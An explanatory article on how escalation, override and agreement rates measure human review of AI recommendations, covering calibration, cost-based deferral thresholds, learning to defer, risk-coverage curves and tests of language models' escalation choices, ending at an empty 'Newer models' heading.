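# Escalation, override and agreement rates as measures of human review of AI decisions

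## How human review of AI recommendations works

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system proposes a decision about a case and a person has the power to accept or change it. Courts use it for bail, police forces for assessing the danger to victims of domestic violence, hospitals for reading scans, and lenders, insurers and online platforms for large volumes of routine decisions. Organisations and their regulators often judge the review by three figures: how often the AI passes cases to a person, how often the person overrules the AI, and how often the two agree. Laws increasingly require the review to be real. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the UK, a decision is still automated if a person merely rubber-stamps the AI's output, according to *Meaningful human involvement* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data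 protection regulator.

### From a case to an outcome

An AI system receives a case, such as a loan application, a head scan or an uploaded video, and produces an AI recommendation, which is the decision, score or action it proposes for that case. Many systems attach a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the output is to be correct.

The AI system then either decides the case alone, which makes it a released case, or passes it to a person, which is an escalation. An escalation needs a trigger, such as a confidence score below a set threshold or a rule covering certain kinds of case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that escalation will happen by itself. A system can compute a high uncertainty for a case and still decide it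 if nobody built in a mechanism for deferring. In the EDPS's example, a well-designed welfare system would alert an official when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared.

The reviewer, the person who receives the case, sees the AI's recommendation and either accepts it or decides against it, which is called an override. A later outcome may show whether the reviewer or the AI was right.

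*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) follows these steps through a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the marked scan, notices a false alarm or a missed bleed, judges whether the mistake endangers the patient, and changes the report. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. The paper also distinguishes two jobs that are both called human review. In a handover, the person takes over where the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot a bad output, often with no warning from the system. Escalation supports handover, while a useful override depends on error detection, and a hospital could do one job well and the other poorly.

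The last step, the outcome, is often missing, and which outcomes are missing depends on the decision. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that a judge learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if the judge releases him. Lenders likewise see repayment only on the loans they grant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had to develop new statistical tools to address it when they studied bail overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

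In content moderation, some errors are discovered only when a user complains. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned around 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' own procedures. This is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to contest.

### Reviewing every case, or only the escalated ones

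In some settings, such as US bail decisions, a person decides every case and the AI only advises. Many courts use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which explains the tool to courts, states that the judge always makes the final decision on release.

McKay describes an older tool, used in Kentucky from March 2011, that scored defendants on twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior conviction for a misdemeanour added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the category but not the total, and at first they received no advice on how to act on it. In June 2011, the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. In the months just before, 90% of cases had fallen into those two categories,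 and judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them. The economist Alex Albright, whose study McKay reports, compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. The scoring had not changed, but the new law raised lenient decisions by 50% for defendants just below the line and did not change decisions for those just above it.

A risk category alone does not recommend an action, so it does not define what counts as an override. Before June 2011, an "override rate" for Kentucky judges would have depended on which bail decision the person counting chose to pair with "moderate risk". Once the legislature attached a recommendation, a judge could clearly follow it or depart from it.

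Spanish police also consider every case, with a tool called VioGén that estimates the risk of repeated domestic violence. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, it uses 35 questions to place a woman in one of five risk levels, from "negligible" to "extreme". Her protection depends on the level, with an officer following up within 30 days at medium risk and within a week at high risk. Officers may overrule the score. A 2014 study found that they accepted it 95% of the time, and officials gave about the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report. Both figures predate the overhaul described in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). An acceptance rate of 95% could result from very good scores or from officers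 hardly checking them. Juan Jose Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers on how police use the tool, because the studies do not exist.

Where volumes are larger, people tend to see only a fraction of the cases. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives a figure of 94.1% for the first half of 2026, out of about 104 million removals in the EU. TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct, a figure that excludes violating content its systems missed. In consumer lending, the US company Upstart, whose AI assesses borrowers, said in May 2026 that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side.

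The type of decision or the danger of a situation can trigger escalation, even when the AI is not uncertain. In WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, contractors use AI to help check certain claims and requests for treatment. A human clinician must review any denial, however confident the system is, according to *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse*, by the law firm Parsons Behle. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a remote supervisor of self-driving cars who does not watch the fleet continuously. The cars escalate critical situations to the supervisor but make split-second decisions themselves.

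*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a person who approves each decision "in the loop", one who monitors and steps in on exceptions "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and looks only at aggregate performance "over the loop". An organisation may also have someone check a sample of outputs, which can include released cases that the reviewer would otherwise never see.

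Staff may not review AI recommendations the way their organisation's policy says they should. The ICO describes an employer whose recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ratings therefore determine which candidates get the manager's attention. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions.

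### Escalation, override and agreement

The three rates measure the behaviour of different actors. The escalation rate is a share of all cases, while the override and agreement rates are shares of the cases a person reviewed.

| Rate | Calculation | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Escalated cases ÷ all cases | The AI system's choice of cases, including the threshold or rule its operators set |
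| Override rate | Overridden recommendations ÷ reviewed recommendations | The reviewer's response to the cases that arrive |
| Agreement rate | Reviewed cases where reviewer and AI reach the same decision ÷ reviewed cases | The AI and the reviewer together |

An organisation can calculate its escalation rate before any reviewer opens a file. Where a person sees every case by design, the rate is uninformative. The override rate describes what reviewers do, but it also depends on the quality of the recommendations and the mix of cases reviewers receive.

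Agreement is the most ambiguous of the three terms. If the reviewer sees a yes-or-no recommendation first and then accepts or overrides it, the agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so reporting both adds nothing. The agreement rate becomes a separate measurement when the reviewer records a first judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, because it then compares the recommendation with a judgement formed independently of it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also asks institutions to document agreement between system operators, which means between two people. To interpret a statement that "agreement was 95%", a reader needs to know who agreed with whom and what each had seen beforehand.

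In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and must approve or reject each one. Suppose that every application has a right answer and that the AI's recommendation is wrong on 600 of them. The AI escalates 1,500 applications to the lender's staff, including 360 of the 600 errors, and releases the other 8,500.

| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 360 | 1,140 | 1,500 |
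| Released | 240 | 8,260 | 8,500 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The lender's software automatically records the right-hand column during the month, along with each time staff accept or override a recommendation. The lender can therefore get the escalation and override rates the same day with only a query to the log.

No log records the other two columns. To fill them in, the lender could wait, perhaps for years, to see which borrowers repay, but it still wouldn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could also pay experienced underwriters to re-decide a sample of applications from scratch, though their decisions would only be another opinion about who will repay. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for auditing decision logs, which for this lender would mean 1,000 files a month.

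Regulators ask for evidence about both overrides and errors. In *Human review*, the ICO tells organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, and to test the system's accuracy, recording the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the error they will tolerate. The EDPS checklist gives "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as examples of performance indicators. The error detection rate is much harder to measure, because someone has to know which recommendations were wrong, while override frequency only requires a count. A busy organisation will therefore probably report override frequency first.

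### Automation bias and calibration

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS traces it partly to trust in the system's apparent expertise, which is strongest where the task is specialised and reviewers feel unqualified to disagree. Fear also plays a part, because a reviewer who overrides a recommendation that later turns out to be right may expect to answer for it. In an experiment that the EDPS cites from the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested classification beside each. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible as well. The EDPS also cites HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed it although the decision was theirs. This is weaker evidence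 of automation bias because reviewers should often follow a good tool, whereas the mammogram researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. An ordinary log can record both a carefully considered acceptance and a habitual one as "accepted".

An AI system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 90% confidence to 1,000 recommendations, about 900 should be correct. If only 750 are, it is overconfident, and a lender that escalates only low-confidence cases will release many errors it did not expect. A reviewer is well calibrated when their reliance on the AI matches its reliability, but they can meet this standard overall and still misjudge individual cases. If an AI is wrong on 6 recommendations in 100 and the reviewer overrides 6 in 100, the rates match, but all six overrides may have been of correct recommendations. Appropriate reliance is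 a stricter standard, which requires following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues connect it with the most demanding form of effective oversight, in which the person and the AI together can outperform either one alone.

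## Which cases an AI system should escalate

The lender in the example has an escalation rate of 15%, because its AI system passes 1,500 of the month's 10,000 applications to staff. A manager can use that rate to plan staffing, but not to tell whether the staff received the right applications.

### What the escalation rate leaves out

Escalation recall is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that it escalates. The lender's AI gets 600 applications wrong and escalates 360 of them, so its recall is 60%. Escalation precision is the share of escalated cases in which the recommendation was wrong, here 360 of 1,500, or 24%. The error rate among released cases, here 240 of 8,500, or 2.8%, is the measure that matters for applicants whose files no person opens.

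Now suppose the software picked its 1,500 applications at random. Errors make up 6% of all applications, so staff would see about 90 of them. Recall would drop to 15% and precision to 6%, and the error rate among released cases would be 6%, the same as if the lender had escalated nothing. A perfect selection would send all 600 errors to staff, but the escalation rate would be 15% however the 1,500 were chosen.

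A change in the escalation rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 15% to 10% after a software update, the AI may have improved, someone may have lowered the confidence threshold, or the new version may be overconfident.

A very low escalation rate can be enough if the escalated cases are well chosen. Loon Lens is an AI tool that reads abstracts and decides which studies belong in a systematic review, a structured summary of all the research on a question. *Validating Loon Lens 1.0 for Autonomous Abstract Screening* compared its decisions on 3,796 citations with those of human screeners. The tool was right on 95.5% of them, and its errors were concentrated among the studies it had included with low or medium confidence. Simulated human review of those 145 citations (3.8% of the total) raised accuracy to 98.2%. This implies that errors fell from about 170 to about 70, so recall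 was roughly 60%, the same as the lender's, at a quarter of the escalation rate. Also reviewing the 76 citations included with high confidence removed only about 30 more errors. Real screeners make mistakes, so live review would probably improve accuracy somewhat less.

### A threshold from costs

How many cases are worth escalating depends on what a review costs and what an error costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work this out for a single case. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, c_l the labour cost of a review, and c_w the cost of a wrong decision. If the reviewer is always right, escalating costs c_l. Releasing the case costs nothing if the AI is right and c_w if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

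c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose a review costs the lender $50 and a wrong decision costs it $200. The threshold is 1 − 50/200, or 75%. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right about an application, releasing its decision without review has an expected cost of $60, so the lender should pay $50 for the review. At 80%, the expected cost is $40, so the review isn't worth paying for. The threshold rises to 90% when an error costs ten times as much as a review, and to 98% when it costs fifty times as much. In their survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) trace this kind of cost-based rule to work by Chow in 1970. They also warn that the cost of declining a case is hard to set and depends heavily on context.

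A wrong approval and a wrong refusal rarely cost the same. If a wrong approval loses the lender $2,000 in unpaid principal and a wrong refusal loses it $200 in interest, the rule gives a threshold of 97.5% for recommended approvals and 75% for recommended refusals. Staff would mostly check approvals because the rule counts only the lender's losses, even though a wrong refusal is the error that hurts the applicant. The WISeR pilot in Medicare requires a clinician to review every denial, which in effect assigns a very large loss to a wrong denial.

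The same arithmetic applies to a month of escalations. With perfect reviewers, a batch of escalations pays for itself only if its precision exceeds c_l/c_w, which is 25% for a lender with $50 reviews and $200 errors. This lender's precision is 24%. It spent $75,000 on 1,500 reviews and avoided 360 errors that would have cost $72,000, so escalating nothing would have saved it $3,000. But the 1,500 cases probably include some where the AI had a 55% chance of being right and others where it had a 90% chance. The lender should keep escalating the first kind and release the second.

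All of this assumes the AI's stated confidence is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju model miscalibration as a constant bias μ, so that the AI states p + μ when its true probability of being right is p. This has the same effect as comparing p with a threshold shifted by −μ. An AI that overstates its chances by 10 points escalates only when its true chance of being right is below 65%. It releases a case with a true chance of 68%, at an expected cost of $64, when a review would have cost $50. An AI that understates its chances by 10 points escalates everything below 85%, including a case at 80% that could have been released at an expected cost of only $40. The paper proves that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

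Overconfidence also lowers the escalation rate, so a manager who only watches that rate could think the AI has improved. A constant bias is easy to fix, because the lender can measure it and raise the threshold on stated confidence from 75% to 85%. If the AI overstates its chances of being right on self-employed applicants and understates them on salaried ones, no single threshold works for both groups, and the lender would have to recalibrate each one separately.

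### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer gets a particular case wrong with probability ε, escalating it costs c_l for the review plus an expected ε × c_w for the reviewer's errors. Escalation is then cheaper when

c_l + ε × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w − ε.

With an ε of 15%, the lender's threshold falls from 75% to 60%. The same formula applies whether the case is escalated to a person or a machine. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives it for a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger one. Once the small model has finished its work, the threshold is the stronger model's chance of being right minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost.

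| Chance that the AI is right | Expected cost of releasing | Cost of escalating to a perfect reviewer | Expected cost of escalating to a reviewer who errs on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $90 | $50 | $80 |
| 70% | $60 | $50 | $80 |
| 80% | $40 | $50 | $80 |

In the middle row, the reviewer's fallibility changes the decision. On a yes-or-no question, a well-calibrated AI is always at least 50% sure of the answer it recommends, since it could otherwise recommend the opposite. So at these costs, no case is worth escalating once ε goes above 25%.

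For escalating a whole batch to be worthwhile, precision now has to exceed c_l/c_w plus ε. If the lender's staff err on 15% of the 1,500 applications they receive, they make 225 errors where the AI would have made 360. The lender has then paid $75,000 to avoid 135 errors, and it breaks even only if each error costs about $556, eleven times the price of a review.

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation is wrong exactly when the AI is wrong, so ε equals 1 − p. Escalating a case then costs c_l + (1 − p) × c_w, which is always more than releasing it. An organisation with such reviewers pays for reviews that correct none of the AI's errors, however well its system chooses which cases to escalate.

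ε also varies from case to case, and it tends to be highest where the AI is least sure. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, studied this with ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the scans, about 14 of them per exam, and tissue analysis supplied the correct diagnosis. The doctors' error rate rose as the AI's certainty fell, so the scans that were hard for the AI were often hard for them too. The AI's error rate rose faster, however, and below a certain level of certainty the doctors did better. An organisation that estimates ε from its reviewers' average accuracy will therefore tend to expect too much from them on the cases it actually escalates.

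### Learning to defer

A low p means that the AI is unsure, but confidence scores alone do not show whether a person would do better. Two applications at the lender illustrate the difference.

Suppose a lender's AI has decided two loan applications, and that a wrong decision costs $200 and a human review costs $50. The AI has only a 70% chance of being right about the first, because the applicant's income dropped sharply last spring. The file contains an employer's letter explaining that the applicant was on parental leave. The AI can't use the letter, but an underwriter who reads it will be right 98% of the time. Releasing the decision without review has an expected cost of $60, compared with $54 for escalating it. The second applicant started a business two months ago. The AI has a 60% chance of being right and the underwriter has a 62% chance, because neither can predict how the business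 will do. Releasing this decision has an expected cost of $80, compared with $126 for escalating it. The lender should escalate only the first application, even though the AI is more confident about that one.

Methods that train a system to make this comparison are called learning to defer, a term Ruggieri and Pugnana trace to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel. Much of the theory comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020). *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* proves that a system aiming only to minimise errors should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. The calculation can also include a penalty for consulting the expert, and a constant penalty gives the threshold derived above. Chow's older rule is the special case in which the total penalty for deferring is the same whatever the expert would have answered.

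Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by treating "defer" as one more answer the AI can give. The training data record the correct answer and the expert's decision for each case. Training always rewards the correct answer, and it also rewards deferring if the expert was right. In those cases, the developer can adjust the balance between the two rewards.

An AI trained together with its deferral rule can make fewer errors as part of a team with an expert than one trained first, with the rule added afterwards. This can be true even though it may be less accurate on its own. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, partly from information the AI does not have. The AI is a simple model that can only separate cases with a straight line. If it trains on all the cases, it has to fit one line to both groups and probably separates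 neither. If it trains together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one, where a line works well.

The method needs records of expert decisions on cases where the right answer is known. A lender has such records mostly for loans it granted, so the selective labels problem affects the training data as well as the evaluation. The usual systems also keep the threshold fixed throughout a working session, although *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) points out that the expert's reliability changes with fatigue.

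This approach is limited when a case is hard for both the AI and the person, like that of the two-month-old business. The rule releases that case because a review would waste money, but the decision still has a 40% chance of being wrong. Sometimes the AI and the person could settle such a case together. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025), the right answer is one of four categories and depends on two yes-or-no facts. The AI sees one fact and the expert sees the other. Neither can always identify the category alone, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them makes errors, while a method that combines both facts makes none. For some hard cases, the useful step is to give the AI what the person knows, or to ask the applicant for another document.

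### Risk–coverage curves

An organisation can set its threshold anywhere, so researchers usually evaluate a system across all possible thresholds. Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides alone, or 100% minus the escalation rate. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The lender's coverage is 85% and its selective risk is 2.8%. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage, from the AI deciding only its most confident case to deciding all of them.

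Comparing two systems at different levels of coverage is misleading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one language model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks far safer because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but the second looks far more capable because it gives correct answers to 72% of all questions, compared with 4.95%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at the same coverage. At a fixed coverage, the risk can fall only if the AI makes fewer errors or declines more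 of the cases it would have got wrong.

Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains that, for a finite set of cases, this area is the average of the risk for the most confident case, the risk for the two most confident, and so on up to the full set. The table below applies this to two hypothetical systems that each decide ten cases and get two wrong. System A's errors are its seventh and eighth most confident decisions, and System B's are its second and tenth.

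| Cases released | Coverage | Risk, system A | Risk, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 6 | 60% | 0% | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Area (mean over all ten steps) | | 0.08 | 0.20 |

System A has a much better area. But an organisation with enough staff to review two cases in ten would operate at 80% coverage, where A's risk is twice B's. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar reversal in one of its experiments. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, explain that this can happen because the area estimates the risk an organisation would face if it picked its coverage at random, with every level equally likely, and no lender sets its escalation rate that way. A more useful report would also give the risk at the levels an organisation might choose, as *Knowing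 When Not to Answer* (2026) does for 80% and 90% coverage.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, also object to the area, because it gives too much weight to confident errors. System B's error in second place counts at nine of the ten steps, and at the first of those it makes up half of everything released, so it alone accounts for 0.19 of B's 0.20. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the released errors by all cases instead of by released cases, which gives areas of 0.07 for A and 0.10 for B. When they ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, switching measures changed the top three on five of the six. On one dataset the usual area gave a better score to a method that was both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. A few highly confident errors caused this. Many of the images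 behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the better method's worse score was partly due to faults in the test data.

Neither version of the area measures what happens to the cases the AI declines. Konuk and colleagues point out that on a curve for the AI alone, risk typically falls as coverage falls, so declining every case appears to be the best policy. They propose a joint curve that counts both the AI's errors on released cases and the doctors' errors on escalated ones. The curve shows the AI's error rate at full coverage and the doctors' error rate at zero coverage. It would be a straight line between the two if the AI escalated at random, and a useful confidence score bends it below that line.

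In the ultrasound data, the joint system did better than either the doctors or the AI alone, but sending more cases to doctors beyond a certain point made the results worse. On images from types of scanner the AI had not trained on, the combination improved the F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, by about 4% over both and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. The best results required more referrals in unfamiliar hospitals than in familiar ones, so a threshold tuned at one hospital may be wrong for another. However, the doctors read these scans for a retrospective study and were not handling a stream of referrals from an AI.

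For the lender, the joint count is 465 errors in 10,000 applications, of which the AI released 240 and the staff made 225. If the lender escalated every application and the staff still erred on 15%, there would be 1,500 errors, well over twice as many as the AI makes alone. People would probably do better on the easy applications, but they would need an overall error rate below 4.65% to beat the mixed system.

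### Scoring the AI on cases it declined

Measuring escalation precision requires knowing what the AI would have decided in the cases it escalated. The lender's system records a recommendation for every application, so only the right answer is missing. Other systems return nothing when they decline to decide a case. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas treat these withheld answers as missing data. They define a system's counterfactual score as its expected performance if it had not been allowed to decline. An organisation needs this score if it might have to use the withheld answers as a backup, for example when no reviewer is available.

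Choe and colleagues show that the score can be estimated if the test cases are independent of the data the system trained on and every kind of case has at least a small chance of getting an answer. Suppose the lender's AI would normally decline to answer on 1,500 applications but answers on a random 5% of them anyway. If 18 of those 75 answers are wrong, the lender can estimate an error rate of 24% for the whole group. If the AI declines to answer on every application from a self-employed person, no statistical method can estimate how well it would have done on them, because its performance could be arbitrarily bad. They suggest that in safety-critical uses, policy may have to require the random answers. Acting on those answers would expose some people to decisions the system had flagged as doubtful, so it is safer to record the answers and let a person decide the cases.

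Measures differ on whether good hidden answers should count in a system's favour. One proposed by Condessa and colleagues in 2017 gives a system a higher score when it would have been wrong on the cases it declines, since that shows it did not decline them needlessly. This suits an organisation that wants to know whether reviewers' time was well spent. The counterfactual score is higher when the system would have been right on those cases, which is more useful to an organisation that may some day have to run without reviewers.

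In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) consider random answers impractical for systems that defer to people, and offer two other methods. One is to compare the AI's recommendations on escalated cases, if they are available, with the reviewers' decisions on the same cases. The lender's AI is right on 76% of its escalated applications and the staff on 85%, so escalation adds 9 percentage points of accuracy on those applications.

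If the AI's recommendations exist only for released cases, the evaluator can compare cases just on either side of the threshold. Applications with 74% confidence and those with 76% should be about equally difficult, but staff decide the first and the AI decides the second, so the difference in accuracy between them estimates how much accuracy human review adds. The estimate holds only near the threshold, but those are the cases that matter when the lender decides whether to move it. At the cost-minimising threshold, the difference should equal c_l/c_w, or 25 points when a review costs $50 and an error $200. If staff are right 83% of the time just below the threshold and the AI is right 75% of the time just above it, the difference is only 8 points. The lender is paying $50 per review for an expected saving of $16, and should lower its threshold.

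Both methods still require the right answers, so the selective labels problem limits them too.

### Deference-Aware Evaluation

Ordinary accuracy tests discourage escalation. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, note that if a mistake and an abstention get the same score, a model should always guess, since a guess might be right. *Deference-Aware Evaluation*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is meant to remove this incentive by counting appropriate deferral as correct, so only confident wrong answers are failures.

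*Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems* applies the framework to six leading AI models that screened 2,729 studies for systematic reviews. The model that ranked first on a standard test, which rewarded finding every relevant study, was among the weakest under the framework, so the standard test could mislead a buyer choosing a screening tool. That model found so many relevant studies because it confidently included too many studies overall. It had the highest rate of confident errors and deferred almost no decisions to humans. The best-calibrated model ranked first on every measure in the framework, whatever confidence threshold was used.

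A system that escalates every case is a good test of the idea, because it never makes a confident error. The table shows scores for four versions of the lender's system, with every escalation counted as correct. The last column gives the total cost at $50 per review and $200 per error, assuming reviewers make no errors.

| System | Escalated | Errors released | Score if every escalation counts as correct | Total cost |
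|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates nothing | 0 | 600 | 94.0% | $120,000 |
| Escalates at random | 1,500 | 510 | 94.9% | $177,000 |
| The lender's system | 1,500 | 240 | 97.6% | $123,000 |
| Escalates everything | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | $500,000 |

The system that escalates every case gets a perfect score but costs four times as much as the lender's. The lottery scores almost a point higher than escalating nothing, even though it picks cases at random.

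The framework credits only "appropriate" deferral, so its scores depend on how that word is defined. If it covers any case in which the AI's confidence was low, a system can still score 100% by reporting low confidence every time. If it covers only cases the AI would have got wrong, the system that escalates everything drops to 6%, but this definition also penalises reasonable caution. Given the lender's costs and a perfect reviewer, an AI with a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 cases would be correct to escalate all of them, but it would get credit for only about 40.

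The framework also uses the gap between its score and the standard one as a diagnostic, but that would not necessarily expose the problem. If the standard score counts the AI's underlying answers, the gap is the share of all cases that the AI got wrong and escalated. That gap is 3.6 points for the lender's system and 6 points, the largest possible, for the system that escalates everything.

Giving escalation its own score solves this. Terven and colleagues give a correct answer 1 − τ points, a wrong one −τ and an abstention zero, where τ is the confidence the user requires. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has an expected score of p − τ, so it beats abstaining only when p is above τ. With τ at 75%, the four systems in the table average 0.190, 0.162, 0.189 and 0 points per application, the same order as their costs. On NQ-Open, one of the two sets of factual questions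 that Terven and colleagues used, their trained answer selector scored less than a system that always abstains.

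## How well AI systems escalate in tests

An AI system could work out which cases to escalate if it knew its own chance of being right and the costs of a review and an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how close language models come to this, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral).

### Implicit thresholds and overconfidence

The test cases came from large datasets of human decisions. A model had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender approved an application, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a user rated higher. A fifth dataset, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, was used as a secondary check.

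Each case took two conversation turns. In the first, the language model received the case and a hint, such as that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The hint came from a decision tree, a simple statistical model, and gave the accuracy of a prediction for that kind of case. The language model then made its own prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. In the second turn, it received that prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate the case to a person.

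The researchers compared escalation rates at different hinted accuracies and fitted a straight line for each model. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation is the model's implicit threshold. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and Qwen3.5-9B's was 56%, so both tended to act on predictions barely better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano's was 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the threshold was above 100%, meaning that the fitted line was still above 50% escalation at a hinted accuracy of 100%. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points above the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points below that of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

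None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt did not mention costs. But a lender's escalation rate could fall sharply if it replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, even if the two models were equally accurate.

To estimate overconfidence, the researchers removed the hint and measured how often each model escalated. They then found the hinted accuracy at which the same model had escalated equally often. A model that escalates 30% of loan applications without a hint, and also 30% when given a hinted accuracy of 85%, is acting as if it had an 85% chance of being right. If it is right on only 75% of applications, it is overconfident by 10 points. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect, since it assumes that a model responds to a number in the prompt as it would to its own uncertainty.

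Averages hid some of the miscalibration. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80% and its actual accuracy 78%, but it was underconfident by as much as 38 points on loans and overconfident by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

### Stating costs, reasoning and training

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lowest expected cost.

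| Condition | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it had both. With more reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less and acted on too many doubtful cases. The runs with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition and the others used 250, so small differences between rows mean little.

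Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked even better. The examples showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on all four main datasets, including the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of the training.

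Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had learned only to use an error estimate, not to produce one, so it invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A lender could supply the estimate by measuring the AI's accuracy on different kinds of application and putting the relevant figure in each prompt.

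The experiment counts past human decisions as correct, which also limits what it can show. For hotel bookings and film ratings, the human decision is what the model is trying to predict, but for loans it is another person's judgement. A model that predicted a refusal would count as wrong if the lender had approved the applicant, even if the applicant later defaulted. Escalating to a person therefore always produces the right answer in this test, whereas real reviewers make errors, which lowers the threshold.

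### Newer models

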